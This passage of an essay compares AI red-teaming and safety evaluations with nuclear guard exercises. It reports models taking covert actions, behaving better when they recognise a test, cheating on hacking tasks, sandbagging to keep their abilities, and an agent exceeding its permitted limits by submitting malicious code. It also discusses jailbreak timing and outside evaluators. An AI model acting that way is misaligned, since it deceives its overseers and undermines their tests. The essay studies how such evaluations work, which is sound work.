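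Scoring even a single answer requires a rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper on the defence, uses a grader that checks whether each answer covers at least a set number of topics from a list. Raising that number would reduce the count of successful attacks without making the system safer. Graders also make mistakes. In the public challenge, the automated grader refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that rerunning it would have changed 0.26 per cent of all results.

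UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so counting broken systems cannot distinguish a strong defence from a weak one. It therefore also measures how long its experts need to find one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with requests related to biological weapons. The experts jailbroke the first in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

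When the UK government announced the report, it said that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is roughly 40-fold, but that figure deserves little weight because it comes from one test of each system. If the time to find a jailbreak varies as much as the wait for a random event (an exponential distribution), the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. Expert work is probably less erratic than that, and the need for a new attack is separate evidence that the second system was harder to break.

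The average also hides large differences between subjects, as would any single figure for a whole system. The December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers had put more work into preventing biological misuse.

Expert time gives some idea of how much effort an attack takes, which a yes/no score does not. Seven hours is less than a day's work for a specialist, so it would not stop a determined group that had one. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The measure also depends on the red team. If its members improve with practice, an unchanged defence would seem to get weaker every year.

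### Models that recognise a test

Surprise matters less when testing AI filters than when testing guards, who can become more alert if they know a test is coming. But a developer that knows the prompts in advance could train its filters on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot designed to prevent this, in which Google could not see the outside evaluator's prompts.

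Surprise matters much more in tests of a model's own behaviour. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research studied how often models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, special training cut the rate from about 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in models such as OpenAI's o3. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers established that this recognition itself lowered the rate. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* quotes o3's written reasoning, in which the model concluded that its instructions were "likely part of an alignment test".

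The meaning of the 0.4 per cent therefore depends on how often the model recognised the test. If a model recognises a share a of tests and never acts covertly in those, its rate of covert action in the rest is 0.4/(1 − a) per cent.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Covert actions when it does not recognise the test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 97% | 13% |

In the last row, the rate is as high as it was before the training, so the training would have taught the model only to behave well in tests. The shares are invented, and recognition probably reduces covert actions without ending them. But if a report gives only the 0.4 per cent, readers cannot tell which row is closest to the truth.

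The fall in exercise failures raises a question about nuclear guards that Apollo Research has since asked about AI models in general. Its *Scheming research* page summarises a July 2026 paper that notes a fall in visible misbehaviour, and asks whether models are becoming better aligned with their developers' aims or better at doing whatever they believe the grader rewards. The paper found that the training that companies use for their commercial models makes the models seek reward more. This does not explain the whole fall in misbehaviour, but it is direct evidence of something close to test-specific learning. The published exercise results cannot provide such evidence about guards.

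Models do not always behave well when tested, though. UK AISI set five models hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five sometimes cheated by using shortcuts or forbidden actions. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Two later OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 and 12.6 per cent of runs. Both rates fall within the 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.4, about 11 to 18 per cent, so the results are only weak evidence that the newer models cheat less.

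Cheating can make a model seem more skilled than it is. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, has the opposite effect. A model that hides a dangerous ability could reach the public without the safeguards it needs. UK AISI found that some models can sandbag when told to, but its report, which covers releases up to October 2025, had no evidence of models doing so unprompted. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities that it needed for a long-term goal. The goals that testers wrote into its instructions strongly influenced this behaviour, so these cases do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

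### Outside evaluators and the promises of September 2026

Developers design many of these tests themselves and decide what to publish. In an outside test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version.

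OpenAI says its own external red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public has only the company's word for this. OpenAI may well be right, but the government testers had evidence only about versions before the final one.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman each promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies. Both companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with outside auditors or evaluators.

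On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) its first arrangement for employee-like access, with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that the company may remove only information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need approval to publish.

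OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, and *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), from Mother Jones, describe the terms.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
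| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
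| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come closer to what it promised. Mother Jones argues that OpenAI's evaluators lack the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. thezvi welcomes the agreements but shares this criticism, and adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The terms do give the evaluators some protection. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff have said.

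Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them say they believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

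Financial ties can also create conflicts of interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. Accenture could lose other business if it displeases Anthropic, though it may still do a thorough job.

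Evaluators with access to a company have still criticised it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has corrected the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this and had agreed to publish only a broad summary.

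AI companies are letting outsiders test their systems while the NRC prepares to let licensees run their own exercises. But the NRC must by law evaluate security at every plant, whereas an AI company can narrow or end outside testing that it agreed to voluntarily. Some states are starting to require outside checks. MINT Research notes that from January 2028, an Illinois law will require developers of the most advanced AI with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. But a compliance audit checks whether a company follows the rules and is not a mock attack, so a company could pass one with safeguards that an expert could break in an afternoon.

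### What AI testers can do that nuclear inspectors cannot

AI tests are easy to repeat. The NRC held 33 exercises in 2025, while Anthropic's automated test used 10,000 prompts. A developer can run the same prompts every time it changes its safeguards and quickly detect a decline in their performance, whereas the NRC would take years to notice a similar decline in a plant's defences.

AI testers can also change one thing at a time. Anthropic tried the same prompts on a model with the filters and on one without them, so it could measure how much difference the filters made. The NRC published no such comparison when it redesigned its exercises. Researchers can also study the effect of surprise. OpenAI and Apollo showed that recognising a test changed how models behaved. An equivalent experiment at a nuclear plant would require staging an attack without warning the armed guards.

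Thousands of red-team prompts written by one program are not thousands of independent tests, because they may all miss the same weakness. Similarly, two force-on-force exercises in the same week may test the same shift of guards.

Unlike mock attackers in a force-on-force exercise, AI testers seldom have to simulate the attack, and a jailbreak that works in a test will usually work on a product with the same safeguards. OpenAI (2026) explains that some hacking tests use deliberately lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do. Those results help show how bad a successful attack could be, but not how likely one is to succeed against the public version.

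Red-team tests still only simulate the harm, because no tester makes the weapon. UK AISI cautions that a model that complies with a harmful request may not pose a real risk, since its answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

Tests of agents, which are models that act on a computer without step-by-step instructions, can also cause real damage. In 122 test runs in 2026, UK AISI found 19 cases, spread over 10 runs, in which an agent exceeded its permitted limits. In one run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project. The institute stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert. AI testers may therefore have to isolate the most capable agents so thoroughly that the tests become less realistic, a compromise that nuclear inspectors also face.

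The greatest advantage may be that developers can compare test results with real use. The NRC has no known assault on an operating plant to compare its exercises with, whereas people try to misuse AI systems all the time. Anthropic accepts reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and public forums if the jailbreaks expose information about biological threats. OpenAI reported that using a model that can work alone for long periods revealed failures. It built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access, and concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

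Real use is an imperfect check, because a developer can count only the misuse it detects. The developer also cannot see what people do with open-weight models, because people can download them and run them on their own computers.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

A nuclear plant changes slowly, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. In May 2025, three months after its public challenge, Anthropic moved its bounty to the newer Claude Opus 4. By January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) had presented a successor to the original filters. Outside testers, including UK AISI and its American counterpart, had attacked various versions of this successor. The 2025 results are still useful as a record of the earlier system, but they do not measure how secure the new one is.

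Later models are not always safer. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than the company's earlier models. The institute has also found almost no link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Developers cannot assume that a good result will carry over to the next version. OpenAI says in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it may repeat red-team assessments periodically or after changes to its systems, but it does not promise to.

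Attacks on AI systems also spread more easily than attacks on nuclear plants. Terrorists who learned how another group had beaten a plant's guards would still need people, weapons and training. A jailbreak is often just text, so anyone who receives a copy may be able to use it. In UK AISI's comparison, testers beat the first system in 10 minutes because its weakness was already public.

The success rate of an average attacker can be misleading, because one attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with the others. If one attacker in 339 can find such a jailbreak, the chance that at least one of 1,000 similar attackers will find it is 1 − (338/339)^1000, or about 95 per cent.

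A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also correct a weakness quickly and for every user at once, whereas a nuclear licensee may need time to build a new wall. The speed of the response may therefore matter as much as the number of jailbreaks, but a test that freezes the safeguards, as Anthropic's did, does not measure that speed. Developers of open-weight models cannot correct weaknesses this way because they cannot change the copies that people already have.

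### What a published result should state

Some reports already give readers part of what they need. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states the dates that the assessment covers, describes the access each company gave, and says whether the companies removed anything important to its conclusions. A red-team result offered as evidence of security should state:

- how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many separate attempts they made, including those that gave no usable result;
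- how skilled the attackers were, what reward they could earn, and how much access they had to the system and its inner workings;
- what limits they faced, such as a deadline, a fixed list of questions or a ban on certain methods, and whether the developer could change the defences during the test;
- what counted as a success, whether the testers set that rule in advance, and how many attacks partly succeeded;
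- how much expert time each success took;
- for tests of a model's behaviour, how often the model recognised the test;
- who designed, ran, graded and paid for the test, and what the developer could keep out of the report;
- which version and settings the attackers faced, what has changed since, and whether anyone outside the company has tested the corrections.

A developer can publish all of this without describing a single working attack.
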